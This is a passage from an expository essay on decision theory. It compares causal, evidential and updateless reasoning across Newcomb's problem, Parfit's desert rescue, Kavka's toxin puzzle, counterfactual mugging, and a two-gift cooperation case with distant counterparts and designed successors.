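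Spohn treats Newcomb's problem in the same way. In Eells's picture, some unknown factor influences both the predictor and the agent's decision. The agent knows its own beliefs and desires, so its act gives it no further evidence about the prediction, and it should take both boxes. In Spohn's picture, the predictor responds to the decision itself. Self-knowledge then gives the agent no reason to take both boxes, because its decision causes the prediction. Spohn compares this with an odd variant of the smoking case, in which the desire to smoke causes cancer by a route that doesn't involve smoking. A person in that position would be better off without the desire.

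The obvious objection is that people facing Newcomb's problem start thinking about it only when they see the boxes, after the predictor has made its prediction. Spohn answers that they may have been committed to taking one box all along and only discover this by deliberating. He concedes that this sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account, but points out that people have many beliefs they have never thought about, such as that there are no polar bears in Africa. Barnett suspects that the two theories are equivalent. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, also reaches the one-box answer, but with a causal model that includes some non-causal knowledge.

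Spohn allows a single decision to cover a whole course of action. If the agent decides on Monday to give on both days, Friday's gift carries out that decision. An agent that knows it made this decision, and knows that it carries out its decisions, learns nothing from the gift. But Spohn also holds that one can't regard a matter as decided while expecting to decide it again. If the agent expects to think afresh on Friday, Monday's decision covers only Monday's gift, and the agent hasn't yet decided what to do on Friday.

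His theory also assumes that when an agent decides, it is certain which decision situation it is in, though it may not have foreseen that situation and may later forget it. On Monday, therefore, the agent has this self-knowledge about Monday's decision but not about Friday's. By Friday it may have lost its self-knowledge about Monday, and then its decision on Friday can give it evidence about what it decided on Monday.

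None of this gives the agent a reason to be generous to a distant counterpart. Spohn's argument for taking one box requires the decision to affect the prediction, and nothing the agent decides can affect a counterpart beyond its causal reach. Any common cause of their choices must come before the agent's decision, as it does in Eells's account. Spohn explicitly denies that purely evidential connections should guide decisions, and he would not advise a person with a gene for smoking to abstain.

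### Learning the policy by deciding

Someone who builds passwords from the names of websites will sometimes find his method ambiguous, for instance when a site has changed its name. He picks one version on a whim. Months later, having forgotten which he picked, he chooses on a whim again and usually gets in. He couldn't have stated his rule beforehand, and he learns what he chose earlier from the choice he makes now.

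An agent that learns its policy only in this way can't use the tickle defence as Eells first presented it, because the agent lacks the relevant self-knowledge when that knowledge is needed. Richard Jeffrey offered a version for such agents, in which the beliefs and desires that matter are the ones the agent has at the end of deliberation. An act may be evidence about the world early in deliberation, but by the end the agent knows where its thinking has led and learns nothing more from doing the act.

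Knowing one's own policy does screen off the later choice in one trivial respect, since an agent that is sure it will give on Friday learns nothing from giving. But the agent was trying to decide whether to give, and for that it needed to compare the two options while both were still open.

In Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation, as Huttegger describes it, an agent keeps shifting its probabilities towards whichever act currently looks better. As the agent becomes more certain of what it will do, the evidence its act provides shrinks towards nothing.

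The two-gift case shows the consequence. Let *p* be the agent's current probability of giving, and let its evidential influence on the counterpart be 2.56 × *p* × (1 − *p*). This is an arbitrary formula, chosen so that the influence is 0.64 when the agent is evenly divided, as in the model of the types, and zero when it is certain. With 3 at stake, the gift is worth

7.68 × *p* × (1 − *p*),

and it costs 1. An agent that starts evenly divided finds that giving is worth 1.92, so it leans towards giving. As it does, the worth of the gift falls, and at a probability of about 85% it equals the cost. If the agent became any more confident, giving would no longer be worthwhile, and its confidence would drop back. An agent that starts out only 10% likely to give finds the gift worth 0.69 and talks itself into withholding for certain. Where each agent ends up depends on where it began.

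Skyrms found the same pattern in Newcomb's problem, where an evidential agent may settle on two boxes or get stuck just short of certainty that it will take one. This counts against the claim that deliberation always brings EDT into line with CDT. Huttegger argues that without an assumption Skyrms shared with Eells and Jeffrey, the two theories agree more widely and conflict only when agents expect not to be fully effective. The outcome also depends on what the agent learns from deliberating. If it learns only which act it is likely to choose, and nothing about the beliefs and desires behind the choice, the evidential connection doesn't weaken and the agent almost always ends up taking one box.

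Whether the agent's deliberation on Monday screens off Friday's gift depends on whether the agent will go through the same calculation on Friday. If it will, the agent learns the result by completing the calculation on Monday, and the gift adds only evidence that nothing went wrong in between. If the agent will have new considerations on Friday, or will weigh the old ones differently, no amount of deliberation on Monday can fully screen off the gift.

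### Can an agent treat its own act as a symptom?

Causal decision theorists have a more basic objection. They think an agent that reads its own choice as a sign of its type is treating the choice as a symptom it has discovered, when the choice is up to the agent. Spohn gives a reason to ignore such evidence. To work out which act is best, an agent needs to know its options and what they would bring about, but not how likely it is to choose each one. The agent may well have beliefs about that, but they play no part in the decision. In the basic models Spohn uses to find the best act, the act therefore has no causes, so the agent can't read it as a symptom of an earlier cause such as a gene. His fuller models do include the decision that causes the act, but the agent's beliefs about how it will decide still play no part in finding the best act.

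*Egan and Agents* builds a similar restriction into EDT. It offers a test for cases in which the evidence would mislead the agent. In those cases, the agent replaces its conditional probabilities with fictive ones that are equal for every act. If the two-gift case fails the test, a single figure would replace both 0.82 and 0.18, and the gift would be worth nothing.

Evidential decision theorists can reply that they don't need the probability of the act either, only the probability of the outcome given the act, which an agent can have without any opinion about what it will do. They can add that ignoring the evidence leads to strange calculations. Suppose two identical deterministic programs with identical inputs can each either send the other $1,000,000 or keep $1,000 for itself. If a program is 99% sure its twin will keep the money, CDT assigns sending an expected value of $10,000. But a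 program that sends the money always gets $1,000,000, because its twin does the same.

We can test such a connection by imagining practice rounds with toy money. A player who tries every trick he can think of against a good enough predictor still finds the closed box full whenever he takes it alone. It would be odd to disregard this when the money is real. The smoking case does less well on this test. If half of all people have the lesion, the connection between smoking and the lesion could hold only if a player who abstained in a thousand practice lives were free of it in nearly all of them, which doesn't fit a rate of one half. So the connection probably wouldn't hold for people experimenting freely. An evidentialist can therefore say that statistics about smokers don't apply to Susan while she deliberates, and still take a near-copy's choice seriously.

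Whether or not the causal objection is right, it applies only to the act the agent is now choosing. On Monday the agent isn't yet choosing Friday's gift. Unless it can settle both days' choices at once, it can treat the gift as it would treat another person's future act, and ask what the gift is evidence of. The objection does apply on Friday, when the agent has to decide whether the gift's value as evidence is a reason to make it.

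### Who controls the earlier choice?

People who accept acausal reasoning still disagree about whether it amounts to control over the past. Suppose someone copies the two deterministic programs on Monday, and the programs make their choice on Friday. An archived copy of either program, given the same inputs, would make the same choice. Some decision theorists conclude that the program on Friday controls, in a sense, what Monday's program was going to do. Its choice doesn't change what the archived copy would do, which was always fixed. But the future is also fixed in a deterministic world, and we still say that agents control parts of it. These theorists argue that if agents can control parts of a fixed future, they can control some of the past in the same sense.

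Others accept the same recommendations but reject this description. In their view, an algorithm that runs in several places controls what happens after each run. The later self includes this algorithm, but also memories, moods and a week's more information that weren't there on Monday. They compare the later self to a longer calculation. For example, one person uses a calculator to check whether 7 divides 1,331 and bets on the answer. Another person later uses a second calculator to test whether 1,331 is prime, which involves the same check. It would be strange to say that the primality test determined the bet.

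On this view, a complete later self controls its own past only if an exact copy of it existed earlier, and even then it controls only the parts of that past it hasn't yet observed. If it had already seen the result of the earlier copy's choice, it would know something that the earlier copy didn't, so the two would no longer be exact copies.

The defenders of control grant that this is a coherent way to talk, but it still seems to them that an agent whose algorithm also runs in a creature ten light-years away is controlling something other than itself. Much of the disagreement is about the word "you". The second description is still the better guide to Friday's gift, because it focuses on the part of the agent's reasoning that also ran on Monday. The gift is good evidence about the earlier choice if the agent gives after a simple comparison of pros and cons that it also made on Monday, but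 weaker evidence if the gift depends on a conversation it had on Wednesday, since the earlier self never ran that calculation.

The evidence a choice provides also depends on how settled the agent is on a decision theory. If the agent has firmly adopted one, a simple choice depends little on its individual traits, and many others may run the same short calculation. If it is still torn between theories, its choice depends on its temperament and the last argument it heard. The choice is then stronger evidence about that agent in particular and weaker evidence about anyone else, including its earlier self, before it heard that argument.

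### When two selves disagree about how alike they are

An agent can only partly find out how similar two selves are, or how similar it is to its counterpart, though the discussion so far has treated this similarity as fully discoverable. It can count how often it gave on both days in past weeks. But evidential influence also depends on conditional beliefs about choices that nobody ends up making, and experience does little to correct these beliefs.

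Suppose Alice and Bob can read each other's code but can't work out what it will do. Alice considers publicly committing to cooperate. Using rules of thumb that have worked well on other programs, she judges that Bob would react badly, so she drops the idea. Bob, using equally successful rules of thumb, had concluded that he would reciprocate. They fail to cooperate, and neither finds out who was wrong, because Alice never made the commitment. Their disagreement about how Bob would have reacted could last indefinitely, even if they agree about everything that actually happens.

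Alice and Bob might disagree even if they share all their evidence, because what happens is only weak evidence about what would have happened otherwise. Discussion may not help, since each has to judge what the other's assurances imply about the other's code, using the same rules of thumb. Occasionally trying the rejected option at random would give them some evidence, but they would be acting against their best judgement and could disrupt cooperation that was already working.

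Within one set of beliefs, if Friday's gift makes Monday's more likely, then Monday's makes Friday's more likely too. This symmetry can fail between an agent's earlier and later selves, because their beliefs can differ. The earlier self may regard Friday's gift as a good indication of its own policy, while the later self thinks it has changed so much during the week that what it did on Monday is no guide to what it does now. The policy may also screen off the gift for one self but not the other, because screening off depends on probabilities, and theirs differ.

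In the two-gift case, giving is worthwhile if the agent's influence on the counterpart is more than one third. Suppose that on Monday the agent estimates the influence of Friday's gift at 0.6, making the gift worth 1.8, but that by Friday it will think of itself as unusual and lower its estimate to 0.2, making the gift worth only 0.6. It will then withhold the gift. If the agent can foresee this on Monday, it should stop expecting to give, however confident it is in its current estimate. But it needn't take the refusal as a sign that its policy on Monday is to withhold, because the refusal will come from a belief about itself that it doesn't yet have.

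## Is there still a reason to pay once the benefit has arrived?

Suppose instead that the counterpart chooses on Wednesday, and the agent learns the choice on Thursday, before it has to decide about Friday's gift. By Friday, the agent either has its 3 or knows that it will never get it.

On Monday, giving on both days was worth 0.67 and giving only on Monday was worth 0.50. By Friday, an agent that gave on Monday already knows what its counterpart chose. If the counterpart chose favourably, the agent finishes 1 ahead if it gives again and 2 ahead if it doesn't. If the counterpart chose unfavourably, the agent finishes 2 behind if it gives again and 1 behind if it doesn't. Giving again leaves the agent 1 worse off in both cases, and because the agent already knows the counterpart's choice, giving provides no evidence about it to offset the loss.

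Both calculations are correct. Agents that give on both Monday and Friday meet a favourable choice 89% of the time, compared with 50% for agents that give only on Monday. Those that give twice therefore do better on average, even though each would have kept 1 more by withholding on Friday. Similarly, people who take one box in Newcomb's problem usually end up richer than people who take both, even though each leaves $1,000 behind. But they choose before seeing what is in the closed box, whereas the agent on Friday already knows whether the earlier choice was favourable.

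Monday's figures assume that each type gives as often after learning the counterpart's choice as it would have otherwise. This assumption fits an agent that gives out of habit better than one that thinks about what it has learned. If agents of both types always stopped giving once they knew the counterpart's choice, withholding on Friday would reveal nothing about an agent's type. Giving on Monday and withholding on Friday would then be worth 1.46 instead of 0.50, and the agent would no longer have that reason on Monday to prefer giving on both days.

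Friday's gift may still be evidence about things the agent hasn't learned. After giving on Monday, the agent is about 99% sure that it is a giving type if it hears good news about its counterpart, and 50% sure if it hears bad news. Suppose a second counterpart is of the same type, also with 3 at stake, and the agent doesn't know its choice. Friday's gift is then worth 0.24 after good news about the first counterpart and 1.92 after bad news, so the agent should give only if the news was bad. An agent that takes ECL seriously may believe it has billions of counterparts, and learning what one of them did leaves nearly all the others' choices unknown.

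With a single counterpart, no useful evidence remains. The agent could still have a different kind of reason to give, if giving is part of a plan or policy that is still worth following without that evidence. This reason is easy to confuse with the evidential one on Monday, because both favour giving twice.

### If Monday's self can bind Friday's

Suppose the agent can instruct a bank on Monday to make Friday's gift, and can't cancel the instruction. The bank will send the gift whatever the agent's type and whatever the agent hears on Thursday, so the gift adds no evidence beyond the decision to commit to it. Any evidence about the counterpart has to come from that decision, which the agent makes without yet knowing the counterpart's choice.

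If giving types decide to bind themselves 90% of the time and withholding types 10% of the time, the instruction is as informative as a gift. Giving on Monday and binding for Friday is then worth 0.67. But if both types bind themselves equally often, the instruction lowers the value by 1 and provides no evidence. So an agent that, on Monday, prefers making two gifts can't assume that it should bind itself to make them.

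A bound agent has nothing left to decide on Friday. Philosophers have been more interested in agents that are still free to refuse.

### A rescue in the desert

Derek Parfit described one such agent in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Her car breaks down in a desert at midnight, and the only other driver is a stranger. She offers him a large reward if he takes her home, but she can't pay until they get there. She is a hopeless liar, so the stranger can tell whether she will pay, and he drives on if she won't.

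Once she is home, she should keep the money under CDT, because paying can't cause a rescue that has already happened. The same is true under EDT if she updates on what she knows, since the probability that the stranger rescued her is 1 whether she pays or not. As Barnett points out, someone who follows either theory will foresee that she won't pay, so she can't make the promise convincingly and the stranger leaves her behind. Under updateless choice she should pay, because "pay on reaching home" was the best policy before she knew whether he would rescue her.

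Paying at home proves that the traveller was rescued, but so does refusing, because she can do either only if she got there. The useful evidence was her policy, since that is what the stranger responded to. If he judges people correctly 99% of the time, a traveller still in the desert should put her chance of rescue at 99% if she learns that she is the sort of person who pays, and at 1% if she learns that she isn't. Once she is home, she already knows she was rescued, so learning either no longer matters to her.

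Many people feel that she ought to pay, perhaps because she made a promise or owes the stranger her life. To remove both considerations, we can replace the stranger with an unfeeling machine. It rescues only those who will later burn the money in the street, requires no promise, and breaks down for good before its passenger reaches an ATM. Anyone who would still burn the money must think that the policy alone gives her a reason to burn it.

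### A toxin to drink tomorrow

The link between the benefit and the later act is weaker in the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. Parfit's stranger wants to be paid, but the eccentric billionaire in Kavka's original doesn't care whether anyone drinks the toxin. The stakes are higher than in Spohn's version. The prize for intending at midnight to drink the toxin is $1,000,000, and the toxin makes the drinker painfully ill for a day.

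If the person who received the offer checks her bank account before it is time to drink, she should not drink according to both CDT and EDT, because the toxin would put her in pain for a day and leave her balance unchanged. Under updateless choice, she should drink, provided that the scanner finds the intention only in people who would go through with it. If she could sincerely intend to drink and then change her mind, that would be the best policy. Kavka ruled out tricks such as hypnosis or a side bet that would make drinking worthwhile. He concluded that we can't form an intention at will when we expect to have no reason to act on it.

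CDT and EDT can disagree if she hasn't checked her account. Suppose that among people who don't check, 90% of those who drink have the money and 10% of those who don't drink have it. Under EDT, drinking is then worth $800,000 more than not drinking, minus what she would pay to avoid being ill, while CDT still recommends not drinking. Reading her bank statement would remove this evidential reason entirely, whether or not the money was there. Clearly remembering what she intended at midnight might also remove it, for the reasons behind the tickle defence.

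Spohn's single decision, made the night before, explains how she could earn the money, but it doesn't give her a reason to drink if she reconsiders the next day with the money in her account.

### Paying after losing the toss

In both of these cases the payer has received something, but in counterfactual mugging, a problem Vladimir Nesov posted online in 2009, she never does. In the version Barnett discusses, a psychologist who is good at predicting people tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he gives the agent $1,000,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid him $5 after tails. The coin lands tails, and he explains the game and asks her for the $5.

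CDT and EDT both recommend refusing. Paying is good evidence that the psychologist would have predicted payment, and so that she would have won the million if the coin had landed heads. But she knows that it landed tails, and an agent that updates gives no weight to prizes in a situation she knows she isn't in. From a standpoint before the toss, however, a policy of paying is worth

½ × (−$5) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,997.50,

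and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Updateless choice therefore recommends paying.

Barnett's own theory has the agent evaluate what her policy causes, but it needs a rule about observations to determine whether she should pay. She should refuse if she treats the coin as having landed tails, and pay if she treats it as still equally likely to land either way. Barnett proposes that she choose her policy without using anything she has observed between the time the policy came into existence and the time she acts. She still uses those observations to work out what the policy tells her to do.

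One objection to this rule is that a swindler could exploit it by tossing the coin until it lands tails and only then asking for money. Barnett replies that this is a different game, with no million to be won, and that his theory recommends refusing to play it. This reply works only if the agent can tell which game she is in. If she thinks there is a 99.999% chance that the psychologist is a swindler, her chance of winning the million is still worth about $5 before the toss, and paying roughly breaks even.

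He admits that he has no compelling argument for paying in counterfactual mugging on its own. His case for the rule is that it gets the traveller out of the desert. But one might think the traveller should pay because she benefited from being willing to pay, and this reason doesn't apply to someone who lost the toss.

| Case | What the benefit depended on | What the agent knows when it decides | CDT | EDT with updating | Updateless choice |
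|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert rescue | The stranger's judgement of whether she would pay | That she is home | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| Toxin | The intention the scanner found at midnight | Whether the money has arrived | Refuse | Refuse | Drink, if only those who would drink pass the scan |
| Counterfactual mugging | A coin and the psychologist's prediction | That the coin landed tails | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
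| Friday's gift | The counterpart's own reasoning | What the counterpart chose | Withhold | Withhold | Give, if evidence counts in comparing policies |

Friday's gift differs from the other payments because nobody predicted it. The agent decides on Friday after hearing about the counterpart, who chose on Wednesday without any news about the agent. Their decisions may therefore have little in common, even if the counterpart's choice closely resembled Monday's gift. Updateless choice recommends Friday's gift only if what agents do after such news is good evidence of the type they share with their counterparts. A version of updateless choice that counts only what a policy causes would recommend no gifts at all, because nothing the agent does affects the counterpart.

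### Plans worth keeping

The traveller in the desert would pay for a device that punished her for breaking her promise. She would save herself that trouble if she could keep the promise without one.

Edward McClennen developed this thought in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He distinguished three ways of dealing with a plan that one will later want to abandon. A myopic chooser adopts the plan without noticing the problem, and abandons it when the time comes. A sophisticated chooser foresees this and picks the best plan that she expects to carry out, which in the desert may mean not promising. A resolute chooser adopts the better plan and then carries it out *because* she adopted it. McClennen defended being resolute on practical grounds, arguing that sophisticated choosers miss opportunities or spend money on ways to control themselves, and resolute choosers do neither. His argument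 doesn't require the later act to be evidence of anything.

Resolute choice is most appealing when an agent has learned nothing that bears on the plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes people who plan to save for retirement but spend each contribution instead, because a small pleasure seems larger when it is close. They haven't discovered any flaw in their plan, so it is easy to think that they should stick to it. The agent on Friday still wants what it wanted on Monday, but it now knows what the counterpart did. It can reasonably ask why a plan it made without that knowledge should govern its choice now.

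A resolute chooser must also have a plan to stick to. In the mugging, the psychologist explains the game only after he has tossed the coin, so the agent never had a chance to make one.

David Gauthier defended a more selective view in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). On his account, an agent should continue with a plan if she can expect to do better by continuing than if she had never adopted it. The traveller passes this test because she is alive and somewhat poorer instead of stranded. So does the person who drinks the toxin, who is $1,000,000 richer and ill for a day. The loser of the coin toss fails the test because she would have had $5 more without any policy of paying. A country whose nuclear threat has failed to prevent an attack also fails the test if retaliating would leave the country worse off than if it had never made the threat.

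Whether Friday's gift passes Gauthier's test depends on what would have happened without the plan to give twice. If the agent considers only what its plan caused, the plan fails, because the counterpart would have made the same choice anyway and the agent would have kept 2 more. If the agent instead compares itself with agents that give on neither day, who get 0.33 on average, the result depends on the news. After favourable news the agent finishes 1 ahead by giving again, so the plan passes. After unfavourable news it finishes 2 behind, so the plan fails. The test therefore leaves the old dispute over causes and evidence unresolved.

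Both views start from a plan that the agent has already adopted. In *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), the philosopher Christopher Meacham asks whether a decision theory is at fault when agents who follow it need to bind themselves. The paper discusses a case in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time, at ever shorter intervals. The pieces are worth ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, but if she accepts infinitely many, she will lose her place in the Garden of Eden, a loss of 10. Her decision about one piece has no bearing on her decisions about the others. Whatever she does about the rest, taking one more piece leaves her slightly better off, so she should take it according to both CDT and EDT. She takes them all and ends up with −9, although she could have had 0 by refusing every piece.

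Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who devised the case, argue that the theories aren't to blame. If Eve could bind herself, the same theories would let her commit to a finite number of pieces and stay in the garden. Meacham calls the general claim the Binding Principle and rejects it. The principle is that a bad result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. If the principle is right, followers of CDT and EDT can say that the traveller dies in the desert because she can't commit herself, not because she reasons badly.

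He also distinguishes two things that binding might mean. An agent might have extra options, each of which takes her straight to the result of some course of action, like the instruction to the bank. Or she might have extra willpower, so that she always carries out her plans. Willpower doesn't help an agent who follows standard decision theory, because under that theory it is still rational to refuse when the time comes. To benefit from willpower, she would need a theory on which following through is rational.

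Meacham proposed such a theory, cohesive decision theory. As Barnett presents it, the agent chooses a strategy that covers every decision problem she could ever face. She judges it by her *initial* credences, meaning the degrees of belief she ought to have if she had no evidence at all. If π is a strategy, IC₁, IC₂ and so on are the initial credences she might have, Cr is her current credence about which of them are hers, and U(o) is the utility of an outcome o, the strategy is worth

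Σᵢ Cr(ICᵢ) × Σₒ ICᵢ(o : π) × U(o).

The colon can deliberately be read as either EDT's kind of probability or CDT's, so the theory has an evidential version and a causal one. Both versions judge every strategy from the same starting point, so neither the coin toss nor Thursday's news can change which strategy is best. The evidential version recommends Friday's gift if the agent's initial credences support Monday's figures, while the causal version recommends withholding on both days.

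Thinking in policies doesn't always mean acting as if you had already committed yourself. In an example that Barnett developed from a suggestion by Hilary Greaves, a year's gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent. Anyone who registered last year gets a $100 discount, but the agent can't remember whether she did. The best plan was to register and then join. If the probability that she registered is *p*, joining now is worth $100*p* − $50, so she should join only if *p* is at least one half. Following the rest of the plan now won't get her the discount if she didn't register last year.

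### The charge of taking a sure loss

An updateless agent who pays after losing the toss knows what each option will bring and picks the worse one. The philosopher William MacAskill argued in 2019 that this can't be rational. Under his principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent who is certain of the result of every option should take the one with the best result.

His most vivid example involves two open boxes. The left-hand box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if she takes it, and the right-hand box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because she predicted that the agent would take the right-hand box. If she had predicted that the agent would take the left-hand box, she would have put no bomb in it. Before the prediction, a policy of always taking the left-hand box looks better, since it saves $100 and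 the box will almost never contain a bomb. But now that the agent can see the bomb, following the policy means burning to death to save $100.

Defenders of updateless choice can reply that agents who update also suffer sure losses over a series of choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a standard example of a man who prefers computer A to B, B to C, and C to A. He starts with computer C and $100, pays a dollar for each of three swaps, and ends up with computer C and $97. He preferred each swap when he made it. Eve's choices are similar, though her preferences aren't circular.

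Friday's decision doesn't have this structure, however. An agent that withholds after Thursday's news ends up 1 better off than if it had given, whichever way the counterpart chose, and nobody can exploit it step by step. The only complaint against it is that agents that give twice usually meet friendlier counterparts. That is a statistical fact about types of agent, and it is irrelevant to an agent that already knows how its own counterpart behaved.

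People who take one box in Newcomb's problem may find the principle harder to accept than they expect. Suppose an evidential decision theorist takes the closed box home, opens it and finds the million. According to EDT, she should now go back for the $1,000, just as she should take both boxes if she has already looked inside. But if the predictor counts a return visit as taking both boxes, people who would go back usually find the closed box empty. Anyone who thinks she should stay at home thinks she should give up a certain $1,000 even though she already has the million.

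Parfit took a middle position, that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. In an example he borrowed from Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens the safe where he keeps his gold. The robber is likely to kill the whole family even if he gets the gold, because they could report his car's number plate. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. Threats no longer work on him, and he seems unlikely to record the number plate, so the robber leaves. Parfit thinks the man is rational to take the drug but acts irrationally under its influence. On this view, the traveller should make herself someone who will pay, even though paying would be a mistake.

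Barnett sees no mistake, because paying is part of the best course of action open to her. He reasons the same way about the man with the safe. Barnett concludes that even if the robber had fled before the man took the drug, an agent who follows his theory wouldn't write down the car's number, because letting the robber escape was part of the best plan. This seems to take the idea too far. The robber left without relying on the man's silence, so the silence no longer brings any benefit.

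Some of this dispute is about the word "rational". Everyone agrees that the traveller is better off being someone who will pay, and that once she is home, she is richer if she doesn't. But people who agree on both points may still act differently, with some paying and others keeping the money.

Updateless choice also faces objections that don't depend on what counts as rational. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto grants that an agent should be updateless if it only wants to maximise expected value by its starting beliefs. But he argues that updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments, because they can get trapped by bad starting beliefs and they coordinate less well with one another.

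The two-gift case illustrates the problem with starting beliefs. Suppose that on Thursday the agent learns both what its counterpart chose and that the two never shared a type. If it disregards everything it has learned since Monday, it will keep giving because of a similarity that it knows doesn't exist. If it disregards only the counterpart's choice, it needs a reason for treating the two facts differently. It can't decide which facts to disregard after studying them all, because that decision would depend on what it had learned.

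Coordination can fail when both sides try to commit first. Imagine two agents in a dispute, each of which will back down if it sees that the other won't. Each has a reason to commit to standing firm before learning anything about the other, since an agent that waits can be forced to back down. If both commit early, neither backs down, and they end up in the conflict both most wanted to avoid. An agent that waited would sometimes lose the dispute, but it would avoid the conflict.

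### Which earlier standpoint?

Advice to do what looked best beforehand must specify a time and what the agent knew then. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, describe the ex ante standpoint as some earlier time, possibly hypothetical, at which the agent could have committed itself. They point out that for CDT the best policy depends on which time is chosen and on how the predictor works. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem relies on a sample of the agent's DNA taken at birth. CDT recommends taking both boxes from any standpoint after the birth, because a commitment made then is too late to affect the prediction. If the predictor instead scans the agent's brain on Sunday, CDT would favour committing to one box on Saturday but not on Monday.

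EDT's recommendation depends on what the agent knows, not on whether the agent can still affect the prediction. An evidential agent would commit to one box long after the DNA test, provided it hadn't learned the result. Cooper and colleagues use "ex ante" in this evidential sense when they say that taking one box is the best ex ante policy.

In the two-gift case, if the assumption about the types holds, EDT favours Friday's gift at any time before Thursday's news. On Wednesday night, after Monday's gift has been made, a plan to give again still has the advantage of 0.17 that it had on Monday. From Thursday onwards, it has a disadvantage of 1. CDT never favours Friday's gift, because the agent could never causally affect the counterpart. But if someone had scanned the agent on Sunday and rewarded a plan to give on Friday, CDT could have favoured that plan on Saturday.

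The agent may never have occupied the standpoint from which she compares policies. In the mugging, she first hears about the game after the coin has landed, so she never knew the rules before the result was settled. To compare policies, she has to imagine knowing about the psychologist but not how the coin landed. She could also imagine knowing less. Suppose that before she had heard of any such games, she would have thought she was just as likely to meet a different psychologist, who pays $1,000,000 after heads to people who would *refuse* the first one's request. From that standpoint the two prizes cancel out, and refusing is better because it saves $5 whenever the first psychologist's coin lands tails.

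In Meacham's theory, the agent reasons from a point before she had any evidence. Barnett, following the philosopher Preston Greene, objects that this discards too much. He thinks that in Newcomb's problem we reason from a different time, not from a state of ignorance. In his own theory, the agent keeps what she knew before her policy came into existence and ignores only what she has observed since. The answer then depends on when a policy begins, which is far from clear for a person. If the traveller's policy formed in childhood, she would have to ignore most of what she knows about deserts.

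Cooper and colleagues investigate whether CDT could reach the ex ante policy without going back to an earlier standpoint. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, the agent may be unsure whether it is real or the simulation. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that assigns each possibility 50% should take one box even under CDT. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to fill the closed box, and if it is real, taking one box costs only $1,000, so one-boxing is better by $499,500 on average. They prove that this approach and some generalisations of it can be made to match the best ex ante policy under certain conditions. They also find cases in which no reasonable belief about being a simulation would be enough, such as when a small change in the agent's policy produces a sudden jump in what others do.

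The same reasoning applies to the mugging. Suppose that after heads the psychologist makes his prediction by simulating the agent being told that the coin landed tails. An agent who hears "tails" could be either the real loser or the simulation. If she thinks the two are equally likely, and the simulated agent cares about what the real one receives, paying is worth $499,997.50 on average, the same as before the toss. But in this version she isn't knowingly accepting a loss, because her payment might still cause the benefit. The agent on Friday can't use this argument, since its counterpart neither simulated it nor tried to predict what it would do.

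## Which correlations would the earlier self want the later self to act on?

So far, the agent has mostly had no control over what its later self decides. Suppose instead that on Monday it can design the self that will act on Friday, by rewriting its own decision procedure or building a replacement. By Friday, this successor may resemble different distant agents in its reasoning than the earlier self did. An earlier self that follows EDT therefore has to decide which of these resemblances the successor should act on.

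Finnveden argues in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* that the successor should help the agents whose choices were correlated with the earlier self's choice of successor, and should ignore any correlations that only the successor has.

### Three differences between the two selves

In symbols, Alice's evidential influence on Bob, a distant agent, is

d(Bob | Alice) = P(Bob does x′ | Alice does x) − P(Bob does x′ | Alice does y).

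Here x and y are Alice's options, x′ is the option of Bob's that corresponds to x, and the probabilities are Alice's.

Finnveden assumes that nobody observes or predicts anyone else's choice. More exactly, Alice must regard her choice as no evidence about anything Bob might observe, apart from his own choice and its effects. This excludes the predictor in Newcomb's problem and the stranger in the desert. He also assumes that choices are correlated only because the agents may be running similar algorithms. The results might not hold for someone whose starting beliefs contained arbitrary correlations.

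Now suppose Alice chooses on Monday and again on Friday, and in between she learns some fact *e* about Bob, such as that he used to be a lumberjack. If she follows ordinary EDT, her influence on Friday is

P(Bob does x′ | Alice does x on Friday, *e*, Monday's choice) − P(Bob does x′ | Alice does y on Friday, *e*, Monday's choice).

This differs from Monday's calculation in three ways. Alice has learned *e*, she knows what she chose on Monday, and she is asking what Friday's act indicates rather than Monday's. An ordinary EDT agent makes all three changes together, because it uses everything it knows to evaluate the act it is considering. Someone designing a successor can make some of the changes without the others, since Monday's beliefs already imply a figure for most combinations of them.

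| Whose act counts as evidence | Without *e* | With *e* |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier self's | What the earlier self uses on Monday | What it wants its successor to use |
| The later self's | What an updateless EDT successor uses | What an ordinary EDT successor uses |

The choice of row matters if the agent in the two-gift case changes substantially during the week. Suppose it reasons like one counterpart on Monday but, after a lot of reading, will reason like another by Friday. If its influence on the new counterpart is then 0.6 and the stake is 3, an ordinary EDT successor values a gift to that counterpart at 1.8 and makes it. But the agent's choice of successor on Monday is no evidence about the new counterpart, so from the agent's standpoint on Monday, a successor that makes the gift gives up 1 and gets nothing in return.

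### A successor that would cooperate

Finnveden supports this conclusion with an example in which Alice and Bob each choose a successor. Each successor can then pay $1 to send the other side $10. Alice can deploy "defect-bot", a program that never pays, or an updateless EDT agent. The updateless agent uses Alice's original beliefs to calculate her expected payoff from paying and from not paying, then takes the better option. Bob has the same two choices.

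Alice is almost certain that two updateless agents would act alike, and she thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob will deploy one. She also believes her choice of successor is no evidence about which successor Bob deploys or what it does.

If Alice deploys the updateless agent, it will pay. Given that it pays, Bob's successor pays too if it is also updateless, so the expected result is

−$1 + 0.5 × $10 = $4.

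Given that it refuses, the expected result is about zero, because an updateless agent on Bob's side would almost certainly refuse as well.

Yet Alice deploys defect-bot. If she can work out that updateless agents pay in this game, she expects $5 from Bob's side whatever she does, and deploying an updateless agent of her own would leave her with an expected $4. Defect-bot is better by $1 whatever the chance *q* that Bob's side pays, because it is worth $10*q* and the updateless agent is worth $10*q* − $1.

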